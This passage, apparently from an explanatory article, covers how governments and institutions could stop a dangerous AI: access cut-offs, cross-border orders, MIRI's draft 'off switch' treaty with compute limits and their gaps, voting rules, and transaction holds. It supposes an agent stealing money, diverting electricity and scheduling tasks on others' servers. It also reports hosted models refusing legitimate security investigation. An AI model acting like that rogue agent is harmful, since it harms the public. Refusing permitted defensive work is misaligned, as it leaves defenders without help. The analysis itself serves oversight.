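A cut-off can take AI tools away from people defending against an attack. When hosted models refused to help investigate the July intrusion, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A ban on open-weight models, or chips that ran only approved weights, might have removed that option.

The June order against Anthropic had a similar downside, because the security teams and infrastructure providers that used Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks.

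The authorities could approve trusted defenders in advance and exempt them from a shutdown. But a small company may not think to apply until someone attacks it, and an exempted account is valuable to a thief. Hosted providers could also make their models less likely to refuse legitimate security work. Neither measure fully replaces a model on the defender's own hardware. Where possible, the authorities should therefore target the machines used in an attack rather than everyone's access to the model.

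### Orders across borders

A government can enforce its orders against people and machines on its territory, and against foreign companies with offices, customers or assets there. Those orders may conflict with another country's law. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and a California court then blocked the order's enforcement in the United States.

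Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the internet regulator can ask other Chinese bodies to take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules. Blocking the service keeps it from users in China, but it continues to run everywhere else.

Some people therefore want countries to build a shared capacity to stop AI. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez objects that such proposals address how fast companies develop new models, but not who may stop one that is already running.

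Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, have a more detailed plan. They use the term international "off switch" for the technical equipment, laws and institutions that would let countries halt dangerous AI together. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored data centres, where inspectors could check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training.

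That limit is low enough to cover almost any serious training project, but it would miss many machines that can run a finished model. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100 but has more memory, so a server with eight H200s could hold a one-terabyte model while reaching only half the limit. Governments would have to lower the limit to contain a dangerous model that had already spread.

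A shared off-switch would also need a voting rule. Suppose five governments take part, and each has an 80 percent chance of voting to stop in a real emergency and a 5 percent chance in a false alarm.

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Chance of stopping in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | More than 99.9% | 23% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.1% |
| Five of five | 33% | Almost zero |

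Requiring three votes looks best here, but the calculation assumes that the governments decide independently. Allies would probably vote together, and a government whose companies were ahead might refuse to stop them whatever the evidence. Countries outside the agreement could also keep their own chips running.

### Effects that continue after the stop

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Its emails remain in people's inboxes, its payments may have cleared, and a task it scheduled on another company's server will still run. Perez notes that if an agent had diverted electricity from a country's desalination plants, the plants might need days to recover after someone stopped it. Responders therefore have to trace the agent's actions and cancel whatever is still pending.

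Records are easier to restore if the agent could never reach every copy. A hospital could keep offline copies of its patient files and regularly test that staff can restore them. Perez would also give individuals a right to keep copies of their important medical and financial records that no agent can access.

He proposes a delay before some dangerous actions become final. A bank could hold a large transfer, a cloud company could keep deleted files recoverable, and an email service could wait before sending a message to thousands of people. If a bank held an agent's transfers for 24 hours and somebody stopped the agent six hours after its first theft, the bank could cancel all the stolen transfers. If nobody noticed for six days and the agent stole at a steady rate, five-sixths of the money would already be gone. A six-day hold would save that money too, but few businesses could wait that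 long for ordinary payments.
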